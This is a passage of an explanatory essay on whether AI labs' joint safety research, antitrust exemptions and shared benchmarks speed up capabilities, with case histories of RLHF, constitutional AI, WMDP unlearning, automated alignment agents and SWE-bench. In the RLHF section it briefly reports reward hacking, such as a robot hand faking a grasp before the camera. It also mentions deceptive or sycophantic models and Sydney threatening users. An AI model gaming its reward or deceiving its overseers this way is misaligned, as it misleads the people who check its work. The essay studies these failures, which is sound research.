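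The listed risks are:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
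- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries

The exemption for delay covers training and development as well as release. Labs could therefore agree to limit how far AI systems take over the work of building their successors, the kind of speed limit Amodei has proposed in legislation. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

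Labs need no such notice to exchange information or assistance. The bill defines assistance broadly to include software, hardware, data and personnel, so one lab could lend another its engineers or chips. To keep the benefits within safety work, the bill requires the companies to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. No more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. A company that receives help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

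These conditions would be difficult to apply to a method with a capability externality. Suppose OpenAI gives Anthropic a training technique that makes models both easier to supervise and better at long tasks. Anthropic would be using it for a covered purpose every time it trained a model, and customers would also get the better performance. Internal controls that stop the product team from reading a document can't separate two effects of the same training run. The exemption would then depend on whether a court considered the commercial purpose insubstantial.

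The labs would have to prove that they met the conditions only if someone sued, and two labs that both profit from an exchange have little reason to complain about it. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop conduct that was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. That might cover an exchange that brought self-improving AI closer, but it would not cover one that only made models better at ordinary commercial work.

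The bill would narrow the gap between the treatment of joint research and agreed delay but not close it, because only delay requires advance notice. But the bill is looser on delay in one respect. Its exemption for exchanges expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation and boycotts, while its exemption for delays does not. A court would probably exclude them anyway under the exclusive-purpose test, since labs that also fixed prices would have another purpose.

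### The attempt to use the defence bill

The sponsors had already tried to pass the exemption as part of larger bills. In June Latta offered a version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). On 13 July Schiff and Banks submitted another as an amendment to the annual defence bill, printed that day in the Congressional Record. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

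The sponsors' wording on delay became stronger over these weeks. The June and July amendments protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay. The separate bill also protects companies that "enter into agreements" to delay. That change matters for a pause because discussing strategy does not bind anyone, and a lab needs some assurance that its rivals will stop too before it stops.

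The June version gave enforcers more power. Labs had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could remove the exemption if it determined that the labs were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. Under the separate bill, the labs notify only the Justice Department, which would have to persuade a court.

Just Security compares the proposal to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they warn each other about computer attacks. The agencies had announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such warnings, but their statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits, and Congress passed the Act 20 months later. The Act is a good precedent for sharing warnings about AI, but a weaker one for agreements to delay products, because warning a competitor about a virus doesn't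 keep anything off the market.

### Objections to an exemption

Google supports the bill, according to a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). The Trump administration has been hostile to a wider exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chair Ferguson was suspicious of the companies' request, but he said this was his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and said that the president would set AI policy. The criticism later hardened, as the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows.

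But the administration supports some coordination. In April 2026 it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, which would help keep American labs ahead of Chinese ones, though it objected to an exemption that would let American labs slow down together. If its policy follows these positions, labs will find it easier to cooperate on slowing foreign rivals' efforts to catch up than on slowing frontier development.

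Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the administration's view. Six days after Amodei's first essay appeared, four people filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to restrict competition when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's call for coordination. The plaintiffs want governments to write binding safety rules instead, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026).

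These allegations face some obvious difficulties. Executives can share an opinion without making an agreement, and the Supreme Court requires a complaint to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Competitors can also legally lobby together for legislation, even if it would reduce competition, and Amodei's plan asked for government support. None of the companies had made a binding commitment to slow down. Still, the suit shows how soon a lab can be sued after supporting a slowdown. No comparable suit followed OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests in 2025, which fits the view that agreeing to delay carries more legal risk than testing together.

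In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a special exemption. The most common answer in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that the labs don't need one but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

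Several of the experts thought the rule of reason could handle a slowdown. One objected that this would invite agencies and courts to excuse harm to competition because of an unrelated benefit, which the Supreme Court arguably forbade in *Professional Engineers*. If that is right, new guidance would help labs that want to share tests much more than labs that want to pause, because an agency can explain the law but can't overrule the Court. The Chamber chose the panel itself, so the answers show a range of expert opinion but don't establish how a court would rule.

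OpenAI's view that it needs no antitrust exemption makes sense for exchanges like those in Lehane's airline comparison, because each airline still decides for itself how many flights to sell. The same reasoning would cover exchanges of test results, warnings and perhaps safety methods, but not a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to release fewer models. If the labs follow OpenAI's view and do only what current law clearly allows, they will share knowledge and keep competing on speed.

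An American exemption would also leave European law in place. The European Commission fined car makers for restricting technical development, and the frontier labs sell their models in Europe. The Commission could still bring a case over a slowdown that Congress had approved, unless the labs persuaded it that the benefits to consumers justified the slowdown.

Antitrust law is most likely to push safety collaboration towards faster capabilities when labs are willing to share methods that improve their models, and when legal risk, rather than rivalry, keeps them from agreeing to slow down.

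## Safety methods that became capability methods

Labs have already shared a safety method that improved their models, without a joint venture or an antitrust exemption. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) worked together on a safety problem and developed the form of RLHF that OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. The history of RLHF is unusually well documented, so it is possible to ask what the collaboration contributed and what any lab could have learned from the published paper.

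### The 2017 experiment

In reinforcement learning, someone has to define the reward that the AI agent learns to maximise. In a video game the reward can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table. An agent that follows a flawed formula may get high rewards by doing something its designers didn't want. A person could judge everything the agent does instead, but agents practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, so this would take too long.

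Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second neural network, the reward model, to stand in for the person. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent practises and learns to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. Now and then, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
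3. The reward model learns to predict the person's choices.

If the reward model assigns the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

With R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 2, the predicted probability P that the person prefers the first clip is 73 percent. If the person prefers the second clip, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. To save human time, the system trains several reward models and mostly has people compare clips for which the models' predictions differ, although choosing clips this way made results worse on some tasks.

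With 700 human comparisons, agents did nearly as well on simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons, the agents had learned most of the seven games, but in Q*bert they never got past the first level. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a clumsier flip, according to the company's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

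Human feedback had become cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing.

Both companies presented the project as safety research. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) said that safety work had to be open and collaborative so that good practices would spread widely. The two teams also reported ways the method could fail. When people gave feedback only early in training, one agent learned to keep a game of Pong going forever without trying to score. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it.

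### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to language models without DeepMind. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) recalled that a first attempt in mid-2017 had not looked promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and some of the team began turning the method into a product.

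The product was InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. They then ranked the model's answers to another 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, much as the backflipping robot had been trained.

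The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2 percent of the computing needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

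RLHF mainly made existing abilities easier to use, and the small model had no more knowledge than the large one. Almost half of the requests in the ranking data were for open-ended writing, where following instructions matters a lot. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in only partly corrected this. RLHF still counts as capability progress, because customers could get an answer they preferred from a model less than a hundredth of the size.

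OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to a UBS study quoted in the discussion of Christiano's post.

### What the collaboration added

OpenAI would probably have done the 2017 project without DeepMind. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015 and took it up when he joined OpenAI full-time. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. Three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, and they may have made the project faster or better, but nobody has estimated by how much.

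The basic idea was also older than the project. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier research, including papers from 2012 and 2014 that took the same approach to much simpler problems. Their contribution was to show that it worked with modern neural networks and a practical amount of human feedback. They published this immediately, so every lab could read it from June 2017. The spillover rate β₀ was therefore already high, and the collaboration mostly gave its members practical experience.

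DeepMind had that experience from the start, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first, and Google did not open its chatbot, Bard, to the public until March 2023. Knowing the method was therefore not enough to keep up. OpenAI's later work on language models and its decision to release a chatbot seem to have mattered more.

The method did spread as researchers changed labs. By the end of 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all published work on chatbots or assistants trained with RLHF, and each had staff from the 2017 project or the team that continued it. Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had helped found Anthropic. Jan Leike had left DeepMind for OpenAI, where he co-led the InstructGPT work. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped lead work on a chatbot called Sparrow. The joint project may have helped the labs more by training these researchers than by passing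 on a method, though none of the moves was part of an agreement.

### A few days or a few months

In a footnote to his 2023 post, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in that period, but not among the top ten.

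He gave several reasons for thinking the effect was small. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF. As RLHF became more valuable commercially, others would have developed it anyway. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. Finally, avoiding RLHF might only have postponed progress, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested in it more abruptly.

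Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

The two then found they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano could accept. Christiano guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI. If RLHF accounts for at least half of that effect, Habryka's figures imply it brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

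Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it had a free, convenient chat interface and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka expected such a model to be much harder to control, especially when users tried to make it say something outrageous.

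The available comparisons partly support each view. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model of the same size trained only by imitation 73 percent of the time, so RLHF clearly improved the answers. OpenAI also sold two models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and used reinforcement learning only on the later one. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. But the earlier model had also learned from human feedback, since it was trained on answers that people rated highly, and the two models may have had different training data.

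Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened some users in February 2023, looked to Habryka like a test of a chatbot trained without RLHF. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it that way, and Habryka considered the result commercially unviable. Others answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. One of them suggested that RLHF makes a modest difference to good answers and a bigger difference to how often a model gives terrible ones. If that is right, tests of average quality understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company may refuse to release a chatbot that is excellent most of the time but abusive once in a thousand conversations.

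They also disagreed about how soon others would have developed RLHF. Habryka said that apart from OpenAI's offshoot Anthropic, no other capability-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point, but he overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka doubted this because Schulman was himself motivated by safety. The InstructGPT paper partly supports Christiano, since it cites earlier research on human feedback in dialogue, translation and summarization, much of it from outside OpenAI.

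### Evidence that could settle it

An experiment could show how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's appeal. A lab could take one of its old base models and give two teams equal budgets, one to train it by imitation and the other with RLHF. It could then offer each chatbot to randomly chosen users and compare how many came back, how many paid and how often each chatbot produced something the company would have to apologise for. If the imitation model did almost as well, Christiano's low estimate would look much more likely.

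Company records could show how much ChatGPT changed investment. If Google and Microsoft had approved most of their 2023 AI spending by October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT can't have caused most of it.

It is harder to find out when others would have adopted the method. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat, which it released in July 2023. A lab outside the original group therefore found RLHF worth paying for, but by then Meta had seen ChatGPT succeed. A company that had a similar system running in early 2022, without hiring anyone from OpenAI or DeepMind, would be better evidence for Christiano's view.

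Even under the higher estimates, the collaboration would have played only a small role. Suppose all of OpenAI's early work brought RLHF forward by two years, and DeepMind's help accounted for three months of this. If the effect on AI progress is proportional, the collaboration is responsible for an eighth of it, which would be between half a week and one week of Habryka's four to eight weeks.

### Grading each step

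A model rewarded only for its final answer may reach that answer through reasoning that no person would accept. Some safety researchers therefore proposed grading every step, so that models learn to reason in ways people can check. DeepMind researchers tried this on school mathematics in 2022. Grading every step produced about as many correct answers as grading only the result, but fewer reasoning errors.

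In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on harder problems. They had a model write many solutions to each problem and trained reward models to choose the best. The reward model trained on step-by-step grades chose a correct solution for 78 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for one trained on final answers. The researchers called this a negative alignment tax, meaning the safer method also performed better.

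OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a problem at length before answering. This training plausibly built on step-by-step grading, but OpenAI has not published the details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers, and it listed step-by-step grading among its unsuccessful attempts. Reasoning models therefore did not depend on the safety method, even if it helped OpenAI to build one first.

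DeepMind and OpenAI did this work separately. OpenAI also published the 800,000 grades it had collected for individual solution steps, which gave every other lab most of what a private exchange would have provided.

### Written principles

Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in December 2022, replaces some of the human judgments in RLHF with a model's. The model being trained answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. After training on the rewritten answers, it produces pairs of new answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. These choices train the reward model. Anthropic wanted rules that people could read and a way to supervise models that might one day be too capable for people to judge unaided. The resulting assistant was less harmful and less evasive.

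AI feedback also helps with capabilities because a model's judgments cost much less than a person's, whatever the company is training for. In 2023 Google researchers used AI feedback to train a model to summarise text. People preferred its summaries to those of a model trained to imitate examples 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a model trained with human feedback. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2024 report on V3 that it had used the constitutional AI approach, with the model's own votes as feedback. DeepSeek had no safety agreement with Anthropic, but it could use the method because Anthropic had published it.

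### Interpretability and new architectures

One safety reason to study interpretability is to detect dangerous reasoning. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, model components that continue repeated patterns. If a text has already mentioned Harry Potter, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

Most language models are transformers, which need steeply more computation as the text gets longer. University researchers looking for more efficient designs used the finding to build a test and discovered that their models were poor at this kind of recall. They designed a model called H3 to fix this. A successor, Hyena, matched a transformer's quality with 20 percent less training compute on passages of about 2,000 tokens.

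This is a real capability externality, but it probably did not speed up capabilities. H3's designers also used a 2016 recall test unrelated to safety, so they would probably have found the weakness anyway. The people who used Anthropic's finding were academics who had read it, and collaboration between labs played no part.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some safety methods deliberately make a model less capable. In 2024 a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published the WMDP benchmark, 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also published a method for removing this knowledge from a model. The method lowered one model's score on the biology questions from 64 to 31 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its score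 on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point.

Learning this method from a rival does not make a lab's models better at mathematics or programming. The lab also gives up little by using it, though the method may remove some legitimate biology too. Filtering the training data so that the model never learns the material has similar effects. Ouyang and colleagues describe earlier researchers who filtered out documents likely to contain harmful phrases, which made their model less harmful but slightly worse at predicting text.

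Removing a model's dangerous knowledge of viruses could still let a lab release it sooner. How much sooner depends on whether the removal lasts, and other researchers soon restored much of the supposedly removed knowledge with a little extra training. A lab that released a model based only on its WMDP scores would have moved faster without making the model much safer.

### AI agents as safety researchers

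Each of these methods took people months or years to develop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do such work. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to correct one fault, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear, in a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and code on a forum.

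The agents reduced all ten faults they worked on, and their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reported that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

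Five agents cost about $130 in model fees over 6.4 hours ($4 an hour each), not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The comparison is biased toward the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Little in this set-up is specific to safety. A lab could take the code that Chen and colleagues have published, replace the deception tests with programming tests, and have the same agents look for ways to train models to program better. An automatic check in the study rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but a method that improved them would have passed. The study therefore shows that agents can make models safer with little loss of capability, but not how often their methods also increase it.

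Some problems that safety agents work on are close to capability research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The safety motive is that people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic reported that, on one set of chat data, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. A lab that lacks correct answers for some commercial task would want the same method.

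The tools may even help capability research more than safety research, because capabilities are easier to score. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but serious alignment failures might show up only after an agent has worked for days. Each alignment experiment would then take far longer, and Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability as a result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research also depends on judgments that are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing results with errors that nobody notices. A lab that trusted those results would scale up or release its models too soon.

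Automated safety work can also save effort. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a training method that brought an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, to an alignment score of 65 percent. The released version scored 72 percent. The method used about 2,400 training examples, while one published method for open models uses about 300,000 comparisons. The score covers only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix. If the result held more widely, labs could finish alignment training sooner and move staff and chips to the next model.

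In the same experiment, agents that could see each other's results on a forum together closed 23.3 percent of the safety gap, and this fell to 17.1 percent when the researchers removed the forum. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain the difference. If the difference is real, it suggests that labs might gain from connecting their research agents. Agents can read a rival's results and reuse its code within minutes, where a human team might need weeks, and a shared forum would include the failed attempts that published papers usually leave out. Such a forum would raise the spillover rate far more than anything the labs have agreed to so far.

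### Which histories people tell

RLHF is famous because it succeeded, and famous cases like it are a poor guide to what will happen when two labs exchange an ordinary safety result. Suppose labs publish 200 safety methods over several years and five of them improve commercial products. Someone who studies those five and one failure would conclude that safety research usually advances capabilities, although the true rate is 2.5 percent. Even so, one method as useful as RLHF could matter more than the other 199 together.

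Secrecy biases the sample in the other direction. Labs no longer publish much about how they train their best models, so a safety method could be improving them without any outsider knowing. The label "safety" can also mislead. Companies have commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so if safety researchers do that work first, the benefit looks like a side effect of safety research when it is partly the result of ordinary product development.

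For a fairer sample, researchers could list all the safety papers that the main labs published in 2022, including forgotten ones, and trace which methods appear in later reports on commercial models. They could also record whether each method spread through a joint project, a new employee or a published paper. This would show how often safety methods reach commercial models, instead of relying on a few examples, but it still could not show when a lab would have found a method without help. The two people who argued most carefully about this for RLHF knew the history well, and their estimates still ranged from days to months.

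Joint safety research is most likely to speed up capabilities when it produces a method that makes models more useful, and neither lab would soon have developed or read about that method without the other.

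## Shared evaluations as targets and as access

RLHF spread because its developers published their method. Labs can share an evaluation without explaining how they train anything, but the exchange can still affect capabilities. Labs may start training towards the test, and a lab that tests a rival's model gets to use that model, possibly on better terms than a customer gets.

### Safety scores that follow capability

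A safety target can draw researchers into capability work if the easiest way to score well is to make the model more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many safety benchmarks have this property. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of skills such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. To calculate it, they put the 12 results on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This sum captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

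They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each benchmark ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. With five models, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.9. In the table, a higher result on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
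|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
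| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The capability score captures 71 percent of the variation in the 12 capability benchmarks, so they must typically correlate with it at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. By that standard, TruthfulQA is almost as good a measure of general capability as the benchmarks used to calculate the score.

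Whether a test rewards capability can depend as much on its scoring formula as on its subject. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, and another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a formula that measures only calibration error correlated at 0.20. Labs that want to compare their models' calibration can avoid rewarding capability by using the formula that measures only calibration error.

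These correlations show that more capable models do better on the tests, not that working on the tests makes models more capable. A frontier lab already wants more capable models, so TruthfulQA gives it little extra reason to build them. The bigger risk is that using a benchmark as a target changes what safety researchers do. Ren and colleagues give the example of scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems that people can't fully check. Researchers tested their methods on hard question-answering benchmarks, and the term increasingly came to mean step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores. Ren and colleagues also doubt that researchers will keep to rules about how a benchmark should be used. Early work on robustness to corrupted data had measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Safety budgets limit how much any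 of this can speed up capabilities, since safety gets only 5 percent of a lab's compute in Gan's baseline.

The correlations also come from models that varied enormously in size, which makes high correlations more likely. The leading labs' models are much closer to each other. New training methods can change the pattern too. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, but OpenAI reported substantially less of it in GPT-5 than in earlier models. Resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly with capability in the 2024 data, but in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks while general chat models were easier to misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

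### From risk test to coding target

The best-known coding benchmark of recent years came out of work on AI risk. Academic researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. It gives an AI agent a bug report and the code from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent has to edit the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI used it to judge whether its models could act autonomously, one of the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the benchmark made models look less capable than they were. Some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the hidden test required a warning whose exact wording wasn't in the bug report.

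OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers checking each one. It discarded 68 percent of them, often because a single reviewer had objected. In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the new set, compared with 16 percent of the original. The higher score reflected a better test, since the model was the same.

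SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. The best score had reached 74.9 percent by about August 2025 and 80.9 percent six months later. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI gave two reasons. Its engineers had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model could not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent, so the best models had almost no room left to improve.

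The other reason was contamination, meaning models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, slightly more than the whole gain of the previous six months. In one case the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that the project added only in a later version. Claude Opus 4.5 could quote a programmer's comment from one of the solutions word for word.

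OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had launched in September 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes the test as having harder tasks, protection against contamination and code that models had not seen. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the non-profit added the test to its public dashboard to track capabilities and inform debates about safety. Developers were switching to the test at the same time, so the same scores were used both to warn about capabilities and to market models.

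The replacement benchmark lasted less than a year. The top score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3 percent. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete solutions. Some models had also copied the answer from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The ratings firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark for that reason in June 2026. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, and did not name a successor.

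### Whether the benchmark caused progress

Public coding tests have attracted capability work. In 2024, GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of an easier version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold, the software that lets a model search and edit files. With a better scaffold, the same model solved 28.3 percent. A scaffold that helps a model find bugs in one project can usually help it find them in others. SWE-bench tasks also suit reinforcement learning, because a computer can check each answer and reward the model.

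But labs had strong reasons to work on coding anyway, since customers pay for coding agents and the labs use them for their own research. Progress had also begun before OpenAI's version came out. A week earlier, the best agents solved 20 percent of the original tasks and 43 percent of the easier set. OpenAI contributed a cleaner test, which may have helped engineers tell good training methods from bad ones sooner. Nobody has estimated how much time this may have saved.

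Comparing models' progress in different programming languages could show whether SWE-bench Verified sped up that progress. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python, whereas SWE-Bench Pro also covers Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. If labs trained specifically for SWE-bench Verified, their models should have improved faster in Python than in Go while it was the main target, and the gap should have closed after labs switched to SWE-Bench Pro. A test that only its developers had seen could measure both languages. If Python and Go improved equally fast, the benchmark probably recorded progress that would have happened without it.

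Even if SWE-bench Verified did speed up progress in coding, collaboration between labs had little to do with it. OpenAI worked with academics on the benchmark and published it, including the grading software and its reviewers' notes on all 1,699 tasks, so every other lab benefited without an agreement.

### METR's task lengths

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes another measure that AI companies and forecasters watch closely. The measure, called the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks mostly involve software engineering and research. METR first published the measure in March 2025 and calculated it for models going back to 2019, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

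*METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the growth in time horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every seven or eight months) and about tenfold a year since then (doubling in less than four months). The faster trend started before METR published anything, so the measure can't have caused the change, though it could still have helped sustain it.

Some of the apparent speed-up might also come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moving through this range would have appeared to speed up even if they were improving steadily.

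METR has had trouble keeping its measure up to date as models improve. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described that set as nearly saturated, meaning models could do almost everything in it. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

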